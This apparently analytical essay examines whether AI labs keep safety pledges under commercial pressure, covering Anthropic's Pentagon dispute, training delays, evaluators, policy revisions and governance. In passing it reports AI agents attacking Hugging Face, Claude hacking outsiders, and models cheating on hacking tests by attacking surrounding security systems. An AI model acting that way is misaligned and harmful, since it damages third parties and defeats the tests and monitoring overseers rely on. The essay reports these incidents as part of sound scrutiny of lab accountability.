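In 2026, Anthropic lost a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department because it insisted on a written promise that the department would not use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The department refused and threatened to put Anthropic on a list of supply-chain risks, but Anthropic did not give way, according to *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), a profile of the company on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

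The $200 million contract was a modest loss, roughly 2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The government's threat to label Anthropic a risk was more serious, because other companies that work for the government might then stop using it as a supplier.

Some of Anthropic's investors thought Amodei was handling the conflict with the Pentagon badly. Z Finance reports that they complained he would not listen to experienced technology executives even about major threats to the company, and cites the conflict as an example. Investors would have had less reason to complain if Anthropic's refusal had been an obviously good business decision.

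Anthropic may still have expected some benefits. A company that stands up to the government over surveillance can gain customers' trust, especially abroad. It also avoids the kind of fight with its staff that Google had over Project Maven.

Outsiders can confirm this case more easily than a training pause, because the two sides were in open conflict and the Pentagon had no reason to make Anthropic look principled. The refusal is therefore some of the best evidence that a lab can act on its values despite a direct threat to its business.

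But Anthropic objected to only two uses, not to military work in general. It also could not stop the department from buying AI elsewhere. If a rival accepts terms that Anthropic rejected, the refusal keeps Claude out of surveillance and autonomous weapons but does not make the people those systems would affect any safer.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic did not immediately follow OpenAI in pausing in August. It argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

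Less than a month later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of AI agents, if similarly misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. He admitted that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic too, and wrote that every frontier lab should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

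Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the processes used to train them. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had begun work by the end of November.

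Giving a few outsiders desks and accounts costs a company of Anthropic's size very little. The bigger drawback is that they may find something embarrassing and report it. A selfish company might accept that risk if it expected to pass inspection more easily than its rivals, and Amodei did ask governments to require other labs to do the same. But he made the commitment without waiting for governments to act. An honest evaluator would also make Anthropic's other promises easier to check.

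### The 14-day wait and the pretraining delay

In the 30 November essay that disclosed the pretraining delay, Amodei also announced a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, that staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14-day wait. Amodei described his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least at first.

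Anthropic is therefore willing to wait alone for only about a sixth to a quarter as long as it would if every frontier lab had to wait. Race models predict a gap like this, because a lab that waits alone loses ground to its rivals. The 14 days may roughly indicate how long Anthropic would delay out of concern for safety without a common rule.

Critics thought a 14-day wait was far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and said that the driver should stop the car. He pointed out that if AI began improving itself rapidly and went through six more generations of Claude, waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days.

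The actual delay could be shorter than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
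| A 60–90 day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two milestones |

The six-week delay achieves so little in the model because it postpones one training run while the rest of Anthropic's research continues. A waiting period slows the research itself, and does so with every new AI model. Lifland thought the estimate for the pretraining delay was slightly too low, and all the figures are very uncertain. But if they are roughly right, the six weeks that Amodei described as very substantial matter much more for Anthropic's place in the race than for when dangerous AI arrives.

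Investors did not treat the delay as a heavy loss either. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices can move for many reasons, and this one had fallen below its offer price the week before. Still, investors may have thought the delay was trivial or seen it as a sign of good management, and in either case the company seems to have given up less than the word "delay" suggests.

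Other measures in the same announcement may have set Anthropic back more. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff off the teams that make its models more capable. According to Parekh, dozens had already moved to alignment, security and safeguards, and the next group included some of the capability teams' most senior people. Because these people are so hard to replace, moving them slows capability work in a way that delaying a single training run does not. Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better tools for detecting misuse, and it could lose revenue until then.

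Outsiders can't easily tell whether the pretraining delay was real. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public promise would be egregious and that an employee would probably expose it. The risk of exposure offers some protection, but the recent dismissals at OpenAI show why employees at any lab might hesitate to speak up. Embedded evaluators could determine whether the delay was real by comparing it with Anthropic's earlier training schedule.

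### Incidents, laws and sales

The Hugging Face attack influenced both companies, but we can learn little about their motives from it, because executives had reason to fear another incident whether they cared about potential victims or only about avoiding a scandal.

Fear of lawsuits explains OpenAI's pauses better than Anthropic's pretraining delay. Hugging Face and the government agencies were identifiable victims who might have sued or demanded an investigation. Nobody could sue Anthropic over a model it had not started to train, but the company might have been thinking about future lawsuits. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and a record of precautions would help Anthropic defend itself.

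Pending legislation is a more plausible influence on Anthropic. During the autumn, the company was sharing its own draft of a federal AI safety bill with a few congressional offices (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Amodei then presented the company's voluntary measures as proof that it believed in the principles he wanted Congress to adopt. Politics may have influenced OpenAI too, since it confirmed the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump.

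A company may want to influence the law for unselfish reasons. If it wants everyone to slow down, it has good reason to show lawmakers that a waiting period or an embedded evaluator works in practice. But it also gains if the law requires its rivals to do what it already does.

Slowing down could also help sales. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) argued that spending billions on a race to build the largest models may not be the best way to attract customers. If customers prefer cheaper or more reliable products, a lab can spend less on the race and still do well. This explanation fits a general change of strategy better than a six-week delay to one run, after which Anthropic intends to carry on.

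### Karpf's objection

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) wrote that he thought Amodei's concern was genuine, but that "it clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Amodei was calling for a slowdown while preparing to sell shares in Anthropic, and Karpf judged him "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argued that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise the plan whenever it became inconvenient. He concluded that society should not rely on good intentions that money can so easily sway.

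Karpf was particularly sceptical about embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose large fines. Karpf asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a fifth of what the employees beside them earned for similar work, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the company's own funders paid them well, they would depend on the people they were supposed to check. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal.

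The stock market listing is a weaker test of sincerity than Karpf suggests. OpenAI announced in September that it would not go public in 2026, and Altman said that listing would be unwise while safety and alignment work remained unfinished. By Karpf's test, Altman would seem more worried than Amodei, yet Karpf considers Altman less sincere. A company can postpone a listing because its finances aren't ready, or go ahead with one for safety reasons. Some people familiar with Anthropic's plans argued that a public company would face stricter disclosure rules and more outside scrutiny.

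Amodei responds to this kind of criticism by saying that Anthropic has made commercial sacrifices for its mission. He wrote in November that it had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". He had given examples in an October reply to Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the exchange. Amodei's examples included the delay of Mythos, the Pentagon dispute, strict filters against biological weapons, support for a Californian safety law when regulation was unpopular, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

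Amodei acknowledged that someone could find an ulterior motive for each decision. His case is stronger when we consider the decisions together, because explaining them all by self-interest would require a different hidden benefit each time. The Pentagon dispute is particularly hard to explain by self-interest. But Amodei chose the examples himself, so we can't tell from them how often Anthropic took the more profitable course.

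Calvin had listed nine decisions as evidence to the contrary. Anthropic had agreed to $500 billion in deals for computing power, was spending heavily to speed up its own AI research, and had weakened its written safety policy. It had also written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from that letter. Amodei considered the spending ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

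The two lists are compatible if Anthropic's values affect some decisions much more than others. Anthropic has given up a contract, some early sales and a few weeks of training. It has not given up its position as a leading lab, which Amodei says makes it better able to influence other labs. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concluded that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't. Karpf is therefore probably right that companies don't act on concern for others when they would lose their position by doing so, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that this concern never changes anything. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely, but nothing so far has tested that promise.

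### What METR could confirm

METR has tested some of Anthropic's safety claims using non-public information. On 20 October 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much damage. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

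METR was much less satisfied with Anthropic's evidence. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

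The review partly answers Karpf's worry about captured evaluators. METR published serious criticism of Anthropic a month before the largest stock market listing on record, when the company had strong reason to want praise. Anthropic had given METR information that made the company look worse. However, METR could not make Anthropic fix anything. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges's objection that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke.

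Anthropic invited METR researchers to examine internal data and interview staff. In November, the researchers estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They thought much of the speedup came from the help of AI. An outsider who knew only about Anthropic's delays and waiting periods might have assumed that the company was slowing down.

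Evaluators can check whether Anthropic's delay of its training run achieved its stated purpose, though they cannot confirm why the company delayed it. By January, they could establish whether Anthropic's model weights are more secure and whether its monitoring has improved since METR criticised it. METR believed the risk was low in July mainly because the models could not yet do enough harm, and that reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

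## Whether written pledges and company structure hold under pressure

Anthropic can shorten or drop its 14-day wait at any time, since Amodei described it as an experiment. A written pledge could make caution depend less on who runs a company. A new chief executive inherits the pledge and has to explain any decision to drop it. Employees who object to a rushed release can point to a company rule as well as their own opinion. Outsiders can also compare each version of a public pledge with the last, so a company can't weaken it as quietly.

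These advantages shrink if the company alone decides when the pledge applies, whether it has kept it and when to rewrite it.

### Two promises that disappeared

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The promise was hard to apply from the start. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but nobody can measure such a chance reliably, and OpenAI did not say who would estimate it. It also left "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" undefined, so it could always decide that a rival did not qualify. The promise suited a race with one careful project clearly ahead. If several labs came close within months of each other, it would be unclear which one OpenAI should help.

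OpenAI left its promise to stop competing with another project and help it finish first out of the new principles it published in April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported. That month, Altman had compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology so widely that nobody held the ring. By that reasoning, helping one project finish first could give it too much power, but this doesn't explain why OpenAI also dropped its promise to stop competing. In the new document, OpenAI acknowledged that it had become "a much larger force in the world" (quoted by index.vn) and promised to be open about future changes to the principles.

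Google's 2018 promise about weapons was much clearer. It ruled out any technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and it made no exception for what rivals did. When Google dropped the promise in 2025, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a company blog post that described a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security.

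The precise wording of Google's pledge made its reversal easy to notice but did not prevent it. Both companies also appealed to the common good to explain their decisions, so concern for it can help a company justify abandoning a pledge as well as making one.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the first safety framework from a frontier lab. It tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. The original commitment, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

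The policy seems to have changed what Anthropic built. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to develop better classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic switched on the full set of stronger safeguards in May 2025. It might have built something similar without the policy to avoid a scandal, but a rule linking the safeguards to product launches gave staff a reason to finish them on time.

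Other parts of the policy became weaker as Anthropic revised it:

| Version | Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards fell behind, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widened the exception to cover rivals without equivalent safeguards, and doubled the time between tests to six months |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stopped requiring its next security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders |
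| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removed the promise to pause and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Made clear that it remained free to pause if it thought this appropriate |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers |

Anthropic called the May 2025 change minor, but the change made the security standard easier to meet in the same month that the company first had to meet it. The 2024 change was similar. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found it had completed one round of tests three days late. It had also left some basic techniques out of its tests, which could have made models look less capable than they were. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and responded partly by giving itself more time and flexibility.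 Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing small failures, and a three-day delay probably did no harm, but a company that writes its own rules and audits itself can resolve a breach by changing the rule.

Vague triggers caused a bigger problem. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make a detailed safety case once a model could fully automate the work of its entry-level remote researchers. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy raised the threshold to AI that could compress two years of past progress into one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had not simply ignored the danger.

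Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It said that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, and more powerful models were available before a longer laboratory trial finished. Some of the strongest security measures would probably need government help. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act by the time its models became this capable, but American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

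Anthropic's remaining reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would no longer be able to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so their existence alone can't explain the change. The policy had depended on a forecast that other companies and governments would eventually join in, and the forecast was wrong.

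In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. They preferred honesty about these limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also welcomed the new risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally.

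Williams and Freund, who defend the rewrite, already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause under the original pledge. They criticised the company for letting people believe the pledge was binding. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some stopped giving any lab's safety commitments much weight. That loss of trust could also make it harder for labs to hold back together.

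Anthropic delayed a pretraining run nine months after removing its promise to pause, so it didn't need a written commitment in order to act cautiously. But the company chose the length and purpose of that delay itself, whereas the original pledge at least set a condition for starting again.

### Exceptions for what rivals do

Promising to hold back regardless of what rivals do can require large sacrifices, so labs have written exceptions into their frameworks. Anthropic's first exception was narrow, covering cases such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" protection. Anthropic also promised to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

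Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised strong safeguards but reserved the right to weaken them if competitors did less. Williams and Freund explain that it now starts from a lower level and adopts stronger safeguards if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It still commits to some protections whatever its rivals do, including its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It also promises to try hard to match a rival's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost.

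In April 2025, OpenAI added its own exception to its *Preparedness Framework*. The company may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

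These conditions are better than none, but the last one may not provide much protection. If the most careless lab has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own a lot and still be more protective. Other labs with similar clauses could then do the same, and the industry would drift towards the standard of its least careful member, as in Polborn's race model. The requirement not to raise overall risk could prevent this, but only if OpenAI applies it strictly.

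### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI had to apply its framework to a difficult case in August 2026. The framework has two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. OpenAI's rule was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards for such a model. It also expected to update the framework before any model became that capable.

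On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting its safety framework on 18 August. OpenAI restarted the large training run it had paused on 28 August, and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical.

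OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the new safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for an earlier model. In another, researchers gave the models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The earlier model tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

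These are large improvements, and OpenAI also uses monitors to catch requests that the model fails to refuse. But the framework sets no minimum refusal rate for releasing a Critical model. OpenAI decided what was sufficient after building the model, while preparing to sell it.

The rule's wording is loose enough to support two readings. A strict reader could say OpenAI broke it by continuing smaller-scale work on Astra before it had finished testing the new safeguards. OpenAI could reply that the halt applied only until it had specified those safeguards, and that it allowed work to continue only under stricter controls.

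The framework still seems to have had some effect. OpenAI publicly declared that its model had crossed its highest threshold, so companies will sometimes do this even when it means delays and extra scrutiny. However, the Hugging Face attack had already put OpenAI under pressure to tighten its security, and the delay lasted weeks. There is no evidence yet that the framework could stop a release for a year.

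A framework also needs people with the time and authority to apply it. OpenAI formed a dedicated Preparedness team when it published the first version of its framework in December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026, shortly before the company faced its first Critical model. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

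### How well companies keep their commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies had made to the US government in 2023. For their paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they broke each promise into a detailed list of actions and checked which ones the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

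Some of those zeros may reflect secrecy, since a company could guard its weights well but not describe how because the details might help a thief. The scores measure only what companies have shown, which is also all the public and rival labs can rely on when deciding whether to believe a promise.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices in the 12 frameworks would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies stated how much risk they would accept or specified a capability level at which they would pause development.

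The researchers graded documents, so a high score on such a test would not prove that a company behaves safely. But the gaps they found are the ones that give a company the most freedom when a decision becomes expensive. For instance, if a company never states a limit on risk, nobody can show that it has exceeded one.

### When pledges survive in a model

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, used a mathematical model to study which kinds of pledges last. Two developers race through a series of steps towards a prize, B, which takes a safe developer W rounds to reach. Safe development costs a little extra and moves at speed 1. Unsafe development moves at a faster speed, s, but with probability p an unsafe winner suffers a disaster and loses everything. If the prize is large enough for the other costs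 and earnings to matter little, each developer's average reward per round is:

| | The rival is safe | The rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is safe | B / 2W | about 0 |
| The developer is unsafe | (1 − p)sB / W | (1 − p)sB / 2W |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer can also take the whole prize from a safe one, so unsafe development tends to spread until p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast (s = 1.5), these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. When p is between them, both developers would be better off if both were safe, but unsafe development still tends to spread.

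Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other, before the race, that they will be safe. The promise takes effect only if both agree. Some developers keep the promise, some make it and break it, and others openly refuse to make it. Developers that keep it can punish one that breaks it by slowing it down, though this slows them a little too. The researchers simulated a population in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

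Pledges worked well when punishment slowed cheats a lot and punishers only a little. In one example, it reduced a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's by only 0.3. Developers who pledged, kept their word and punished cheats then became the most common type across the lower part of the range where competition favours recklessness. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, false pledgers survived and unsafe development became more common. An outside institution could punish cheats instead, but a smaller penalty again produced weaker results.

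The successful developers in the model promised to be safe only if their rivals did too. If a rival refused to pledge, they raced as recklessly as the rival did, so refusing brought no advantage over them. A pledge can therefore be useful even if it makes an exception for rivals' behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI have written such exceptions, but no rival or regulator can reliably slow down a lab that breaks its promise. Based on the model, this lack of enforcement seems to be a more serious weakness than the exceptions.

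The developers in the model care only about their own success. Shame may deter a real leader from breaking a promise, but in a competitive population that leader could lose ground to less scrupulous ones unless someone also punished those who broke their promises. The model is less helpful for judging when pledges are worth having. It assumes that a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk, so Han and colleagues treat unsafe development as desirable when the risk of disaster, p, is low. If a disaster would also harm the public, safety could be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

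A California law, SB 53, now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic gave up a $200 million contract in its dispute with the Pentagon, so a single fine would not deter a leading lab for long, though the publicity and further investigations might.

Companies can also limit which promises the law covers. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the European Union. The company says it will keep using its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. This arrangement lets a lab promise more than the law demands, but probably means there is no legal penalty for breaking its most ambitious promises.

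### Who can overrule management

A company can also try to restrain itself by giving someone other than its managers power over its decisions. Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. A director can therefore vote to delay a profitable model without having to show that the delay will eventually make money.

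The law permits such a choice but rarely requires it. It does not specify how much weight each interest should get, and only shareholders can sue over how the company balances them. Someone harmed by an AI system might sue for damages but could not ask a court to enforce the company's public purpose.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changed who can bring such a case. Shareholders in an unlisted benefit corporation must together own at least 2% of its shares, which would have been worth almost $40 billion at the valuation of nearly $2 trillion reported before the listing. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. A small group of investors who care about safety could now hold enough shares to sue, but so could investors who think the company gives safety too much weight.

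Anthropic added another check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. Anthropic designed the Trust to gain the power to elect a majority over time. The trustees can therefore replace directors who neglect the mission, and the board can replace the chief executive. Under competitive pressure, the most tempting argument for going ahead is that a company's model adds little to the danger other companies already pose. If Anthropic uses this argument as part of its case for going ahead, version 3.0 of its safety framework requires both the Trust and the board to approve the risk report.

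Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The listing brought in investors who may care more about returns than the mission, although their influence depends on how many votes their shares carry. There is no publicly known case of the Trust overruling Anthropic's managers on a safety choice. The Trust may have influenced the managers privately, or the two groups may never have disagreed.

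At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he chooses decides whether a model is safe enough to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them. Under the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, this committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation and can halt a release. Directors must also consider only the mission, not investors' returns, on questions of safety.

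Much depends on whether the foundation's directors are willing to oppose the business. *OpenAI Report Card*, a highly critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreement, notes that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Directors on both boards can still put safety first, but to stop a risky plan they approved for the company, they would have to overrule themselves at the foundation.

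OpenAI's nonprofit board has overruled management once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. The directors said he had not been consistently candid with them, but did not cite a particular safety decision. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The employees had protected a chief executive from the board meant to oversee him, using the same bargaining power that had let Google's staff block a military contract. A director who wants to stop a release now has to consider whether the staff would accept it.

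OpenAI's public accounts of the Astra decision do not mention the Safety and Security Committee, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether its members questioned the safeguards closely or simply received a report. If OpenAI published the committee's conclusions whenever a model reached Critical, outsiders could see whether anyone with the power to stop a release had seriously considered doing so.

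## Whether one lab's safety practices spread to others

Even a company that kept all its pledges would control only its own models. Anthropic has long claimed that it also influences other labs, an effect Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". The idea is that when one lab shows a responsible practice is possible, competition for staff, customers and reputation pushes other labs to adopt it. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic could make the whole industry's AI less risky than it would be without the company.

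If he is right, one lab's concern for others could change the choices of labs whose leaders don't share it. In the simple two-lab race, a lab that skips its safety tests saves time and loses only the protection the tests provide. In a race to the top, it would also lose researchers or customers, so even a selfish lab would have a reason to test.

Amodei describes several ways one lab's safety practices could spread to others. Other companies can use safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Good practices attract talented people, which encourages rivals to adopt similar practices, and customers and the media sometimes encourage this too. Detailed public analyses of risk can also help society oversee the industry. He thinks people underestimate these effects because they are often implicit and nobody directs them, though he accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom.

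One lab's influence on another's safety practices is hard to verify. When a second lab adopts a practice, it may be copying the first, but a government may also have required it, or both labs may have independently solved the same problem in the same way. The order of events helps distinguish these explanations, as does any sign that the second lab had the first lab's version in mind.

### Job candidates as messengers

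Amodei gives the most detail about hiring. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice he calls X. When a recruit accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in X.

This makes AI safer only if the safety practice really influenced the candidates, the rival company believes them, and it wants to hire such people enough to pay for the practice. A company can also become interested in a practice without adopting it, and Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a company that changed.

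His request is still some evidence of concern for the whole industry. If rivals adopt X, Anthropic loses the recruiting advantage X gave it, so a company that cared only about hiring would prefer them not to know. The message advertises Anthropic, but competitors can also learn from it how to catch up.

Mowshowitz likes the idea and thinks its effects are usually good, but he worries that candidates' statements could give the rival a false impression of what recruits want. People who want a job at Anthropic have to show that they fit its culture, so they may mention X even if it didn't affect their decision.

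Mistaken beliefs about recruits could lead a lab to adopt a new practice but not to keep it. Suppose 100 people choose Anthropic over a rival and 40 of them mention a practice, X, but only 10 would have chosen the rival if it had offered X too. If the rival assumed that X decided all 40 choices, it would overestimate X's recruiting value fourfold. It might then adopt X, which would be good for the public if X makes AI safer. But it would win back only 10 people, and if X was expensive, its managers might drop it once they noticed.

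Researchers move between labs for pay, shares, computing power and colleagues as well as safety, so figures on how many move, or how long they stay, would not show how much safety practices influence them. Before its stock market listing, for example, Anthropic could offer shares that might soon be worth a great deal. A better study would anonymously survey people who had offers from two labs, asking how much pay they would have given up for each safety practice, and then check whether a rival that adopted one of those practices lost fewer candidates afterwards. Until someone does this, the evidence that hiring changes rivals' practices is mainly Amodei's own account, and he sees what candidates tell Anthropic much more clearly than how rivals respond.

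Competition for staff probably spreads visible safety practices more than hidden ones. A candidate can read a lab's safety policy before accepting a job but can't easily find out how well the lab guards its model weights. A rival that wants to impress recruits therefore has more reason to publish a policy than to pay for precautions they are unlikely to notice.

### Customers, published methods and risk reports

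Customers also find it hard to judge how safe a model is. They may push labs to copy protections against leaks or unreliable answers, but they have less reason to demand tests for dangers that mostly affect other people.

Publishing a safety method can help it spread even when nobody applies pressure, because other labs can copy it more easily. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, part of the safeguards it switched on in May 2025, are a possible example. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that some other companies had introduced similar classifiers, but it did not name the companies or say when they introduced them.

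Those companies may have learned from Anthropic, but they also had reasons of their own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most labs' safety frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A lab that took its own framework seriously would have needed some kind of filter once its models became good at biology, and screening requests is a fairly obvious solution. If a rival used Anthropic's published design, that would be better evidence of copying than if it merely had a similar filter. Government demands explain less, because the new laws Anthropic describes require companies to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks but do not prescribe a filter.

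Anthropic also reports that it could introduce safeguards at this level, including the classifiers, on its own and at a reasonable cost. It does not expect the same to be true of the most demanding security measures.

It is less clear that public risk analysis has spread by example. In their review of Anthropic's new policy, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier lab explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed with its models. They also noted that California and the European Union now expect companies to submit similar reports. If more labs start writing them, the reason may be the law more than Anthropic's example.

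METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could examine the risks. Because METR, an outside organisation, ran the pilot, the labs may have been responding to it more than to one another.

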